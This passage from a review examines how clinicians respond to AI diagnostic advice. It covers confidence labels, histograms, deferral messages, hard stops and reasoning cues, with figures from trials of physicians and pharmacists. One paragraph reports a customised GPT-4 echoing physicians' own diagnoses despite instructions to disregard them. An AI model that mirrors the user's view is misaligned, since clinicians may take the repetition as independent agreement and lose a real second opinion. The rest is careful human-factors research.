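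Danish general practitioners made the opposite error. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 of them six written cases of suspected urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative test result, and estimated it again. For some doctors the result came from a urine dipstick, which they used routinely, and for others from a hypothetical AI tool that analysed the patient's history. Huang and colleagues told both groups that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so the same result should have changed the estimates equally in both groups.

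The dipstick moved the doctors' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The AI result moved them by 7.6 points (41%) less. Much of the difference came from doctors who hardly responded. Of those with the AI tool, 34.1% changed their estimates by less than three points in most cases, compared with 6.7% of those with the dipstick.

The doctors also responded too little to negative AI results. With these accuracy figures, a positive result is twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (80% compared with 40%), so it should raise a 50% probability of infection to 67%. A negative result is three times as likely in an uninfected patient as in an infected one (60% compared with 20%), so it should lower a 50% probability to 25%. The doctors allowed for this difference with the dipstick but treated positive and negative AI results as equally informative. They responded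 about correctly to positive AI results, but prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

In other cases, the doctors saw both results together. Some learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, which made the dipstick result largely redundant, but they changed their estimates almost as much as doctors who believed the two results were independent. A complexity flag could cause similar double counting. A physician who is already cautious because the 78-year-old has three chronic conditions might become even more cautious after seeing a flag based on the same conditions.

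The Pakistani physicians relied too much on AI and the Danish ones too little, perhaps partly because of the form of the advice. GPT-4o gave a written recommendation about a whole case, including reasoning that can be persuasive. The Danish tool gave only a positive or negative result, and many doctors said they did not understand how it worked. A hospital therefore can't assume that its clinicians need to be more skeptical of AI. If they already ignore a tool, lowering its displayed confidence would do little to prevent errors and might lead them to reject some of the good advice they still accept.

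### Percentages, labels and similar cases

Suppose the model gives the 78-year-old a 55% probability of pneumonia. The system could display "55%", the words "low confidence", an orange light, or a statement that the model was right for 11 of the last 20 patients like her. All four express doubt, but clinicians may respond to them differently. Huang and colleagues chose a plain positive or negative result partly because Agarwal and colleagues had found that intermediate AI risk scores can make decisions worse. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) found that in a skin cancer screening task, showing well-calibrated uncertainty was not enough by itself, but expressing it as a frequency, such as 11 out of 20, helped.

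Verbal confidence labels help when they are accurate and can do harm when they are not. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 members of the public solved 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right half the time. When its confidence matched its correctness, the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points. When a wrong answer had high confidence or a right answer had low confidence, the gain was only 2 points.

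Fregosi and colleagues also measured the two errors separately. Their index of automation bias compares how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. Their index of conservatism bias compares how often people who had started with a wrong answer ignored right advice with how often they accepted it. For both indices, a value above 1 means that the error was more common than the correct response:

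| AI's stated confidence | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

A low-confidence label protected people from wrong advice, but it also made most of them reject advice that would have corrected their own mistakes. This matters for an entropy trigger because most of the advice it flags may be right. In the intensive-care example described earlier, 154 of the 235 predictions that the trigger withheld were correct.

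A system's accuracy on similar cases is a more specific signal than a general label. *Beyond Confidence Scores*, a 2026 paper by Nikolos Gurney, Ning Wang and colleagues, recommends showing it to physicians. The paper cites a study with 272 participants, which found that information about a system's performance on similar past cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

The participants in the original study, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues' *Beyond Predictions* (2025), were American adults recruited online, not physicians. They guessed whether people in a Californian census survey earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant had ten practice rounds and 40 scored ones, with feedback after every guess. The AI was right 80% of the time.

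To estimate accuracy on similar cases, Behzad and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. It sorted people into groups by characteristics such as age and occupation, and the screen showed how often the first model had been right about the relevant group. The average scores were:

| Help given | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI advice only | 79.0% |
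| Advice and a statement that the AI was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Advice and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Advice and a confidence score | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and they gained only one or two correct guesses out of 40. The ordinary confidence score did at least as well as accuracy on similar cases, so the results give no reason to prefer one to the other. They suggest that expressing doubt about a particular case is more useful than a general warning, since an overall accuracy figure of 80% doesn't show which fifth of the advice to reject.

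*Beyond Confidence Scores* also describes the similar-case figure as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results support this only in comparison with the confidence score, and even that difference was not statistically significant. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the AI's eight errors so that both signals gave a warning for four of them and false reassurance for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the advice, the odds of following it changed as follows:

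| AI's advice | With a confidence score | With accuracy on similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
| Wrong, with a warning | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
| Wrong, with false reassurance | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |

Both signals made people more likely to follow the AI's confident errors. Across all eight errors, these extra mistakes roughly offset the ones the warnings prevented, and neither signal significantly changed how often people followed wrong advice. The higher scores came mainly from people accepting more of the correct advice.

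A clinical flag could have the same effect on the patients it leaves unflagged. Take the earlier example of 1,000 patients, in which the trigger flags 50 wrong and 150 right recommendations and misses 40 wrong ones among the other 800. Suppose that clinicians without any flag follow 80% of all advice, right or wrong:

| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No flags | 72 | 182 |
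| Clinicians follow 50% of flagged advice and still 80% of the rest | 57 | 227 |
| Clinicians follow 50% of flagged advice and 90% of the rest | 61 | 151 |

In the second row, the flag prevents 15 errors but makes clinicians reject 45 more correct recommendations. In the third row, clinicians trust the system more when it shows no flag, so they follow four more of its unflagged errors but accept 76 more correct recommendations. Most of the benefit in this row comes from that added trust, and that benefit disappears if the trigger misses many serious errors.

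### A traffic light for physicians

The best evidence that displaying doubt can help physicians comes from the Lahore group's second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six written cases with or without warnings about the AI. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

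The group with warnings saw two things. One was a statement of ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests. The other was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. To produce the rating, three language models from different developers each gave their confidence in the recommendation, and the system took the average. The registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva gives the planned rule for the colours:

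- Red: the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange: it was above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green: all three models were 100% confident.

Even a green light came with a standard safety warning. The rule for showing green was strict, since a single model at 99% would turn the light orange.

Qazi and colleagues report that the physicians with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is statistically significant, but the true benefit could range from very small to large. The score combined several parts of the physicians' reasoning, including their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and their proposed next steps. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong diagnoses.

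The trial cannot separate the effects of the two warnings, because every physician in the group saw both. Behzad and colleagues' results suggest that the coloured light did more than the statement of average accuracy, but their participants were members of the public guessing incomes. Perhaps the statement made the light more convincing by reminding physicians that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A trial with four groups (neither warning, each one alone, and both) could separate these effects.

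The errors may also have been unusually easy for the light to detect, because the researchers had inserted them into ChatGPT's recommendations and the three models that checked the advice were therefore less likely to make the same mistakes. When a language model makes an error on its own, other models may sometimes share it, and the light could then be green despite the error. The trial supports the claim that physicians respond usefully to a good warning, but a hospital would still have to show that its own trigger can produce good warnings.

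The physicians also knew they were in a study. They had about 12 minutes for each case, and the advice was wrong in half of their cases. A coloured light might have less effect on a busy ward, where physicians have less time and wrong advice is rarer.

### A histogram for pharmacists

A more detailed display had mixed results in a trial with pharmacists. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists checked whether the pills in a photographed bottle matched a reference image. Each made 100 checks alone and 100 with an AI's help. For 15 of the pharmacists, the AI showed only ticks and crosses for the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other 15 also saw a histogram of the probabilities from 50 Monte Carlo dropout runs. One tall green peak meant the runs agreed, and a flat, multicoloured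 chart meant they did not.

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected the pharmacists when the AI wrongly approved a drug. Those shown the histogram rejected the drug 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for those without it. But the AI made this mistake in only two of the 100 checks, so the 15 pharmacists in each group made only 30 such decisions between them. They made 25 correct decisions with the histogram and 23 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

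The other results rest on more decisions. Converting the published percentages into approximate counts gives:

| AI's advice | Decisions in each group | Correct with histogram | Correct without histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a wrong drug | 330 | 317 | 303 |
| Approves a wrong drug | 30 | 25 | 23 |
| Approves the right drug | 900 | 847 | 893 |
| Rejects the right drug | 240 | 207 | 195 |

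Overall accuracy was 93.1% with the histogram, 94.2% without it, and 91.3% when the pharmacists worked alone. The histogram group did better in three of the four situations but worse in the most common one, where the AI correctly approved the drug.

Overall, the histogram seems to have made pharmacists more cautious. Those who saw it let through about 18 wrong drugs, compared with 34 in the other group, but rejected about 86 correctly filled bottles, compared with 52. They made roughly two more needless rejections for each additional wrong drug they stopped. This seems worthwhile, because a needless rejection leads to a second check, while a wrong drug can injure a patient.

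However, 24% of the bottles in the trial contained the wrong drug. If only 1% did and the pharmacists made each kind of error at the same rate, the number of needless rejections for each additional wrong drug stopped would rise to about 66. The researchers also selected extra AI errors for the trial, which lowered the model's accuracy from 98.5% to 79%. A more accurate AI would change these figures again. With only 15 people in each group, a few especially careful pharmacists could account for much of the difference.

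Two analyses of the trial seem to disagree about whether the histogram saved time. Lester and colleagues report that in all four situations, pharmacists with the histogram decided faster than those with only ticks and crosses, averaging 4.8 to 7.6 seconds compared with 5.1 to 9.3. Tsai, Kim and colleagues tracked the participants' eyes by webcam for *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025) and found that those with the histogram looked at the photographed pills for longer, a median of 0.92 seconds compared with 0.80.

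The pharmacists could have looked longer at the pills and still finished sooner, because the eye tracker recorded only about two seconds of steady viewing per check, less than half of the decision time. The groups also contained different people, and those with the histogram were on average about seven years younger, which might explain some of their speed.

The longer viewing is encouraging for premise 3, because a display of doubt should prompt people to recheck the evidence. But it did not always lead pharmacists to the right answer, since some of their rejections were needless. Pharmacists looked at the histogram last before deciding in about half of the checks that included one.

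The two papers share several authors but recommend different displays. Lester and colleagues prefer the histogram because stopping wrong drugs matters more than avoiding double checks. Tsai and colleagues prefer the ticks and crosses because the histogram may overload people doing a fairly simple task. Neither paper tested a plain percentage or a coloured light, either of which might have given the same warning with less to interpret.

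### Learning to read a confidence score

Clinicians may become better at using a confidence score once they have seen how often it is right. In Li and Steyvers' *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 members of the public judged whether an AI had correctly identified the more common colour in a brief display of moving dots. The display contained equal numbers of each colour, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful information. After each of 50 judgements, participants learned whether the AI had been right.

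Li and Steyvers gave different groups different kinds of confidence score. One group's AI was systematically overconfident and another's was underconfident. For a fourth group, the score was reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong:

| Type of score | Correct in first 10 rounds | Correct in last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
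| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for a score that was consistently too high or too low. A reversed score, which was higher for wrong advice than for right advice, was much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

To describe the learning, Li and Steyvers use the equation

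log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the probability the person gives to its being right. The number b represents general trust in the AI, and w represents how strongly the person responds to changes in its confidence. Someone who took every score at face value would have b = 0 and w = 1. The participants started with average values of about 0.60 and 0.69, although individuals varied widely.

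With those average values, a person treats a stated confidence of 90% as about 89%, 50% as about 65%, and 20% as about 41%. People take high scores almost literally but treat low ones as much higher than stated. If clinicians initially interpret scores the same way, a system that lowers its displayed confidence from 90% to 50% will reduce their trust by only about 24 percentage points.

After each round, the model adjusts b and w in proportion to the person's surprise. If the AI is wrong after stating 90% confidence, the person had expected it to be right with probability 0.89, so the surprise is large and both b and w fall. If it is wrong after stating 20%, the surprise is smaller, and general trust (b) still falls, but w rises because the low score was a useful warning.

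This kind of learning depends on feedback that clinicians rarely get. Li and Steyvers' participants found out immediately whether the AI was right, and the experiment took about nine minutes. A physician who treats the 78-year-old for both pneumonia and heart failure may never learn which diagnosis was correct, because the patient could recover either way. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments got immediate feedback, but it was about the patient's recovery, not the label's accuracy, and they learned little from it.

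A hospital could give staff better feedback by having them practice on past cases. For each case, they would see the system's advice and confidence, decide whether to follow the advice, and then learn the confirmed diagnosis. The practice set would need to contain errors at about the same rate as the real system, since too many could teach staff to reject good advice. Staff might need to repeat the exercise after a model update, because a displayed confidence of 70% could then mean something different.

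## Withholding advice and requiring the clinician to decide

A handover takes doubtful advice off the screen, so the clinician cannot follow it. That removes the most direct cause of automation bias, but premise 3 also requires clinicians to judge for themselves. Clinicians who read "the model defers to you" know that a system has assessed their patient and withheld the result. They may decide differently from clinicians who never had a system.

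### The assumption behind simulated teams

Researchers usually estimate the value of handovers without showing one to any clinician. They collect clinicians' unaided decisions on a set of old cases and run the model on the same cases. They then count the clinician's unaided decision for cases where the trigger fires, and either the decision made with the model's help or the model's own answer for the rest. Jabbour and colleagues point out that this works only if clinicians who receive a handover decide as they would with no AI involved.

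In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the trigger flagged 200. The advice was wrong for 50 of them and for 40 of the other 800, so clinicians who followed all of it would be right for 910 patients. Suppose that clinicians working alone would be right for 170 of the flagged 200. The simulated team is then right for 760 + 170, or 930 patients, a gain of 20. But if receiving a handover lowers the clinicians' accuracy on the flagged patients from 85% to 78%, they are right for only 156 of them. The total falls to 916, and the gain shrinks from 20 to 6. A simulation cannot detect this loss, because none of the clinicians in its data received a handover.

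The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found that, on average in recent experiments, people working with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone.

### A test with 259 clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Almost all worked in hospital medicine, and they had a median of five years in practice. The 45 cases came from real patients admitted to one academic hospital with acute respiratory failure in 2017. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to determine whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was responsible.

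Each clinician worked through nine cases, reading the history, drug list, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then estimating the probability of each diagnosis and choosing treatments. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's scores and 134 to see a version with handovers. Before continuing, clinicians in the handover group had to tick a statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment.

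The model made three predictions for each patient, 135 in total. The handover version withheld 28 of them, spread over 23 patients, so a clinician would typically see two scores and one deferral message. Only about 10% of the withheld predictions were correct. The results for those 28 decisions were:

| | No AI | Advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
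| Patients who needed the treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got the treatment without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Showing clinicians the mostly wrong advice increased both needless and missed treatment. Withholding it brought needless treatment back to the unaided level, but missed treatment stayed as high as when clinicians saw the advice.

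The rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% is statistically significant, but the difference in overall treatment accuracy between 62% and 55% is not. Diagnostic accuracy, which Jabbour and colleagues preregistered as their main outcome, recovered almost completely. So the evidence that clinicians decide differently after a handover comes mainly from the rise in missed treatment.

The estimates are also imprecise, partly because the decisions concern only 23 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the 55% figure runs from 40% to 69%. The percentages come from separate statistical models and are slightly inconsistent. If clinicians treat 58% of the patients who need treatment and leave 59% of the others untreated, they must be right 58% to 59% of the time.

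The unaided cases always came first, so the later results could also reflect practice or tiredness. Tired clinicians might overlook treatments, but in the later cases clinicians missed treatment slightly less often on decisions where the model's advice was mostly right. Tiredness is therefore a less likely explanation, although correct advice could have hidden its effect.

Because of an error in how the survey selected its first three cases, some clinicians saw the same patient twice, first without AI and then with it. They could have repeated their first answer, which would have made the handover look more neutral than it was. Jabbour and colleagues repeated the analysis without the second encounters and found that excluding them did not affect the results.

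Even with the extra missed treatment, the handover version did best overall. On the other 107 predictions, which were right 91% of the time, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% with all the advice and 83% with handovers. Weighted by the number of predictions, accuracy across all 135 was about 73% without AI, 75% with all the advice and 77% with handovers. But the researchers chose which predictions to withhold by looking up the diagnoses, so no hospital could build the trigger this result depends on.

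### Why clinicians undertreated

Suppose the screen for the 78-year-old woman shows a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD, and "the model defers to you" for pneumonia. If the overall results apply to pneumonia, then of 100 such patients with pneumonia, 31 would go without antibiotics if there were no system and 42 would if the model deferred. Of 100 without it, about 40 would get antibiotics needlessly in either case. Jabbour and colleagues warn that in respiratory failure, missed treatment may do more harm than needless treatment, since delaying the right antibiotic can be dangerous in a severe infection.

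They suggest two possible reasons for the change. One is that clinicians took the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The diagnostic results are compatible with this. Clinicians who received a handover missed more diagnoses than they did unaided (46% compared with 39%) but made fewer needless ones (21% compared with 28%). Neither difference is statistically significant, but together they suggest that clinicians became less inclined to diagnose the withheld condition, whether or not the patient had it. The statement they had to tick should have prevented this misreading, although people can tick a statement without taking it in.

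The other possible reason is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. The woman's high score for heart failure suggests a cause for her breathlessness, so her clinician may stop looking for pneumonia. An experiment could separate the two explanations by withholding all three scores, so that no other diagnosis stood out. If clinicians still missed treatment more often, the deferral message would be the more likely cause.

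Experience with decision support tools may help. After a handover, missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory and did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often men, and more often physicians. Profession probably doesn't explain the difference, because missed treatment rose by about as much among physicians (11 points) as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points).

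Clinicians also rated the affected cases as slightly harder after a handover (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 1.17 without AI). All of these ratings are near the bottom of the scale, even though the unaided clinicians chose the wrong treatment 38% of the time. Clinicians who find a case easy have little reason to look again, which may limit what any deferral message can achieve.

### How often the withheld advice has to be wrong

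A real trigger has to work from a score such as entropy, so it will withhold much more correct advice than the 10% in this experiment. The same results allow a rough estimate of how much it can withhold and still be useful.

Correct advice raised treatment accuracy from 76% to 81%, so withholding it costs about 5 percentage points. Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 62% to 50%. A simulation would therefore credit each handover of wrong advice with a gain of 12 points, but the measured gain was only 5, from 50% to 55%. If w is the share of withheld advice that is wrong, handovers improve accuracy only when

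gain × w > 5 × (1 − w)

With the simulated gain of 12, w has to exceed 29%, and with the measured gain of 5, it has to exceed 50%. In the intensive-care count described earlier, 34.5% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A trigger with that rate would meet the threshold for the simulated gain but not the one for the measured gain.

The two standards hardly differ for diagnosis, where clinicians recovered almost fully. The same calculation gives 38% with the simulated gain and 40% with the measured one. The intensive-care trigger would narrowly miss both.

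These figures are rough and count both kinds of mistake equally. They also assume that a handover does no extra harm when the withheld advice would have been right. The experiment could hardly test this assumption because it withheld so few correct predictions. Still, the figures show that a trigger can find errors much better than chance and withhold too much good advice to improve decisions.

### Partial, total and silent handovers

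The first experiments on the wording of a handover took place outside medicine, using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues asked people to decide whether the photographs contained an animal. Depending on the condition, people saw the AI's prediction, a message that it had deferred, both, or neither. According to Jabbour and colleagues, this work showed that deferral can reduce the harm from inaccurate AI.

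When the task is a single yes-or-no question about a photograph, withholding the model's prediction leaves the whole decision to the clinician, because no other predictions remain on the screen to influence it. The handovers for respiratory failure were only partial, because clinicians could still see the other scores. If those scores cause the missed treatment, a hospital might consider withholding all three scores whenever the model is unsure of one.

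Removing the remaining predictions for these patients would probably lead to fewer correct decisions overall. The 23 affected patients had 28 withheld predictions and 41 that clinicians could still see. If removing those 41 raised accuracy on the withheld ones from 55% to the unaided level of 62%, a clinician who saw all 23 patients would make about two more correct treatment decisions. But accuracy on the other 41 would fall from 83% to 76%, a loss of about three correct decisions. A partial handover with a clearer message looks like a better option.

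The software can also withhold advice without notifying the clinician. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) describe an auditor, a second model that suppresses the first model's poor predictions, and conclude that this can improve the joint performance of people and AI.

Silent suppression avoids the deferral message, but clinicians can misread silence too. With the hospital version of COMPOSER, for example, a nurse might assume a patient is low-risk when the model could not assess them. On a panel with three scores, a missing score would be obvious, but the clinician would have to guess why it was missing.

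Silence therefore better suits a system that interrupts only occasionally and whose users examine every patient anyway. Silence could be dangerous where staff treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. The respiratory experiment doesn't show which approach is safer, because everyone in its handover group saw the deferral message.

### Asking for the clinician's own view first

A system could ask clinicians for their own diagnosis before showing them anything. A deferral message shown afterwards could influence a revision but not the first diagnosis, so the clinician would still have an independent judgement to return to.

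Studies have tested this idea by varying whether the advice appears before or after an initial decision, and their results are mixed. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed each of 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin conditions. Some physicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then revise their answer. Others saw the suggestion from the start and reconsidered after it had disappeared. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups.

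The order seemed to affect how much physicians relied on the AI. The researchers classed 19 percentage points more of the physicians as "deferential" when a suggestion with a written explanation came first. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), lead author Xuhai "Orson" Xu describes the effect as automation bias.

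The evidence for that effect among physicians is weaker than it sounds. Each combination of the two orders and four kinds of explanation included only about 19 physicians, so 19 percentage points represents three or four people. The definition of "deferential" is also broad, covering anyone who gave no correct answers on the two or three photographs, out of 12, for which the AI was wrong. Without the AI, the physicians' first choice was correct for only 11.5% of the photographs. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would still get every one of those two or three photographs wrong about 70% to 78% of the time.

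The study's more reassuring result is that wrong suggestions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, but the same low starting point left little room for it to fall.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) slightly favours showing physicians the AI's analysis before they answer. Seventy physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Scores averaged 75% with conventional resources such as medical websites, 82% when physicians answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the most practical parts, the final diagnosis and the next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

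In that trial the AI alone averaged 87%, so anything that made physicians rely on it more would tend to raise their scores. But a handover is meant for cases where the advice is probably worse than usual, so the results are weak evidence about the best order for doubtful cases.

Everett and colleagues also found that when physicians entered their own answers first, the AI often adopted them, despite instructions to disregard the physician's view. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. To prevent this, the software should store the clinician's answer and send it to the model only after the model has finished its own assessment. Otherwise the clinician may mistake a repeated answer for independent agreement, and a trigger based on the model's uncertainty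 may not fire.

Another possibility is to interrupt only when the clinician and the AI disagree. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, tested this on 50 pharmacists who checked photographs of filled prescriptions. In one set of 100 checks, the AI's assessment was visible throughout. In another, the AI showed nothing unless the pharmacist's decision conflicted with its assessment, and then prompted the pharmacist to confirm or change the decision. After every check, the pharmacists learned whether their decision and the AI's assessment were correct, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100.

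Mistaken interruptions damaged trust the most. When the AI wrongly challenged a pharmacist who had correctly accepted a drug, trust fell by about 18 points. It fell by 16 when the same kind of mistake had been visible from the start, and by 11 when the AI silently agreed with a pharmacist's wrong rejection. Correct advice of any kind raised trust by only about 3 points. The differences between designs are modest. Kim and colleagues measured trust but not whether the pharmacists made better decisions.

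They suggest suppressing interruptions when the AI has low confidence. A system could use an entropy score to do this, raising a disagreement with the clinician only when the model is confident. Clinicians would face fewer mistaken challenges, but they would get no warning that a case was difficult, so this design would differ from an entropy-triggered override.

Kim and colleagues also describe two earlier studies with opposite results. Physicians diagnosed more accurately when AI advice came after their own judgement, but veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it beforehand, and rarely changed their minds when it came later. Asking for the clinician's view first may therefore protect independent judgement but make good advice less useful. It also takes extra time with every patient, because clinicians must give their view before they know whether the system will hand the case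 over.

### Typed reasons, second opinions and hard stops

Besides a diagnosis, a system can require a typed reason, a second clinician's opinion, or another step before it accepts an order.

Recording a judgement after a handover does not seem to be enough. Clinicians in the respiratory study had to estimate the probability of every diagnosis, including the one the model had withheld, and they still missed needed treatment more often. Requiring a reason might make clinicians think harder about leaving a patient untreated, or they might just enter a stock phrase. If they type the reason after seeing the deferral message, they may only be justifying a decision that the message has already influenced.

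Xu and colleagues suggest that the system request a second opinion only when the AI's advice substantially changes a clinician's first assessment. For handovers, a hospital could request one when the first clinician decides against treatment, since missed treatment is the error that increased. The second clinician should ideally decide before hearing the first one's answer. This would require fewer reviews than having every flagged patient reviewed twice, but it would not reduce needless treatment.

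The strongest measure is a hard stop, which blocks an order until the prescriber takes a required step. A randomised trial published in 2010 showed that a hard stop can be both effective and dangerous. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe how their team tested one at two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania. The hard stop concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin.

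The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, mostly residents, to the hard stop or to standard practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. Clinicians in the hard-stop group who tried to combine the drugs saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering one accepted reason, preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. They used that reason for only seven of the 194 alerts.

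The hard stop worked as intended in 57% of cases, meaning the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, the same was true of 13.5% of the occasions when an alert would have appeared. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was right to deny the control group the hard stop. After six months it ended the trial early because treatment had been delayed or missed for four patients in the hard-stop group, about 8% of the 52 whose prescriptions had set off the alert. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, the university's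 health system.

Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because the team had not reviewed the records for bleeding among patients who received both drugs. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies of prescribing alerts, almost all of which reported better prescribing, and mentions this trial's treatment delays as an exception.

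A hard stop is even less suited to a model deferring to the clinician than to a dangerous drug combination. The Pennsylvania researchers knew which response they wanted in most cases, but when a model defers, the system has no preferred answer to enforce, and someone still has to decide. If the system blocked every order for the 78-year-old until her physician had decided whether she has pneumonia, it could delay the diuretics she needs for heart failure.

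A less risky version would let urgent orders through but prevent the physician from closing the assessment while the pneumonia question remained open. The system could send a reminder if nobody had answered within an hour. This would address the danger of a forgotten decision. The warfarin delays also suggest forgetting, because in two of the four cases a patient went without a drug for three days after the block, far longer than it takes to phone a pharmacist.

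### Cues that support the clinician's reasoning

A deferral message leaves clinicians to think through the case themselves, without giving them information to help. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied displays that provide information about a case without necessarily recommending anything. Each piece of information, which they call a reasoning cue, might be an unusual feature of the patient, the risk of a particular outcome, or how often other clinicians gave a treatment to similar patients.

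To generate the cues, the researchers trained a model on the records of about 15,000 intensive-care patients with suspected sepsis. For each new patient, the system finds the 100 most similar past cases and compares their features, treatments and outcomes. They built eight types of cue into seven displays, including one that gave a conventional treatment recommendation. Twenty-five physicians training in intensive care thought aloud as they planned treatment for four complex patients, three with an AI display and one without.

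The cues often changed the physicians' reasoning, and seeing an option on the screen could be enough to make a physician consider it. For one patient, diuretics appeared in some form on every AI display. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered giving diuretics, compared with one of the six who had no AI, and nine of the twelve went on to give them.

Another patient's display listed a history of heart-valve disease as unusual. That history might be a reason not to give more fluid, but her latest heart scan showed no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the cue looked for more evidence, decided that the old problem had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI was willing to give her more than a litre.

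This comes closer to what premise 3 requires than a bare handover does, because the physicians examined the patient's data again and reached their own conclusions. But Sivaraman and colleagues recorded how the physicians reasoned, not whether their decisions were right. More fluid could have helped the patient with the old valve problem or harmed her. The groups were also very small.

Some cues still work much like advice. Physicians sometimes abandoned a plan when they saw that few others had chosen it. If the earlier clinicians had made the same mistake, the display would pass it on. The physicians generally preferred concrete evidence about similar patients to broad recommendations, and some wanted to form their own impression before seeing an unusual feature. A system could therefore ask for the clinician's view before showing the cues.

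For the 78-year-old, the panel could display a notice that the model has no reliable pneumonia score, along with what makes her unusual, perhaps a higher fever and white blood cell count than most similar patients with heart failure. That would remind her physician that infection is possible, which might counter the undertreatment that a deferral message seems to cause.

The most complex patients may have few close matches, which would weaken this approach. Sivaraman and colleagues' interactive displays gave no recommendation about a treatment when fewer than ten of the 100 similar patients had received it. One physician said that such a display had the potential to be the most useful but "never really provided an answer". A high complexity score often means an unusual combination of conditions, so the system could lack useful comparisons for the same patients whose advice it withholds. Simpler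 cues, such as a drug interaction or an abnormal result that the model did not use, do not require similar patients and might be more dependable.

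## Alert fatigue when complex patients are flagged often

In the experiments described so far, clinicians saw a handful of flags in one sitting. On a ward they would see flags every day, and premise 5 requires that the benefit persist under those conditions. The main threat is alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts after seeing many unhelpful ones. Hospital staff already know it well from alerts about drugs, overdue tests and sepsis.

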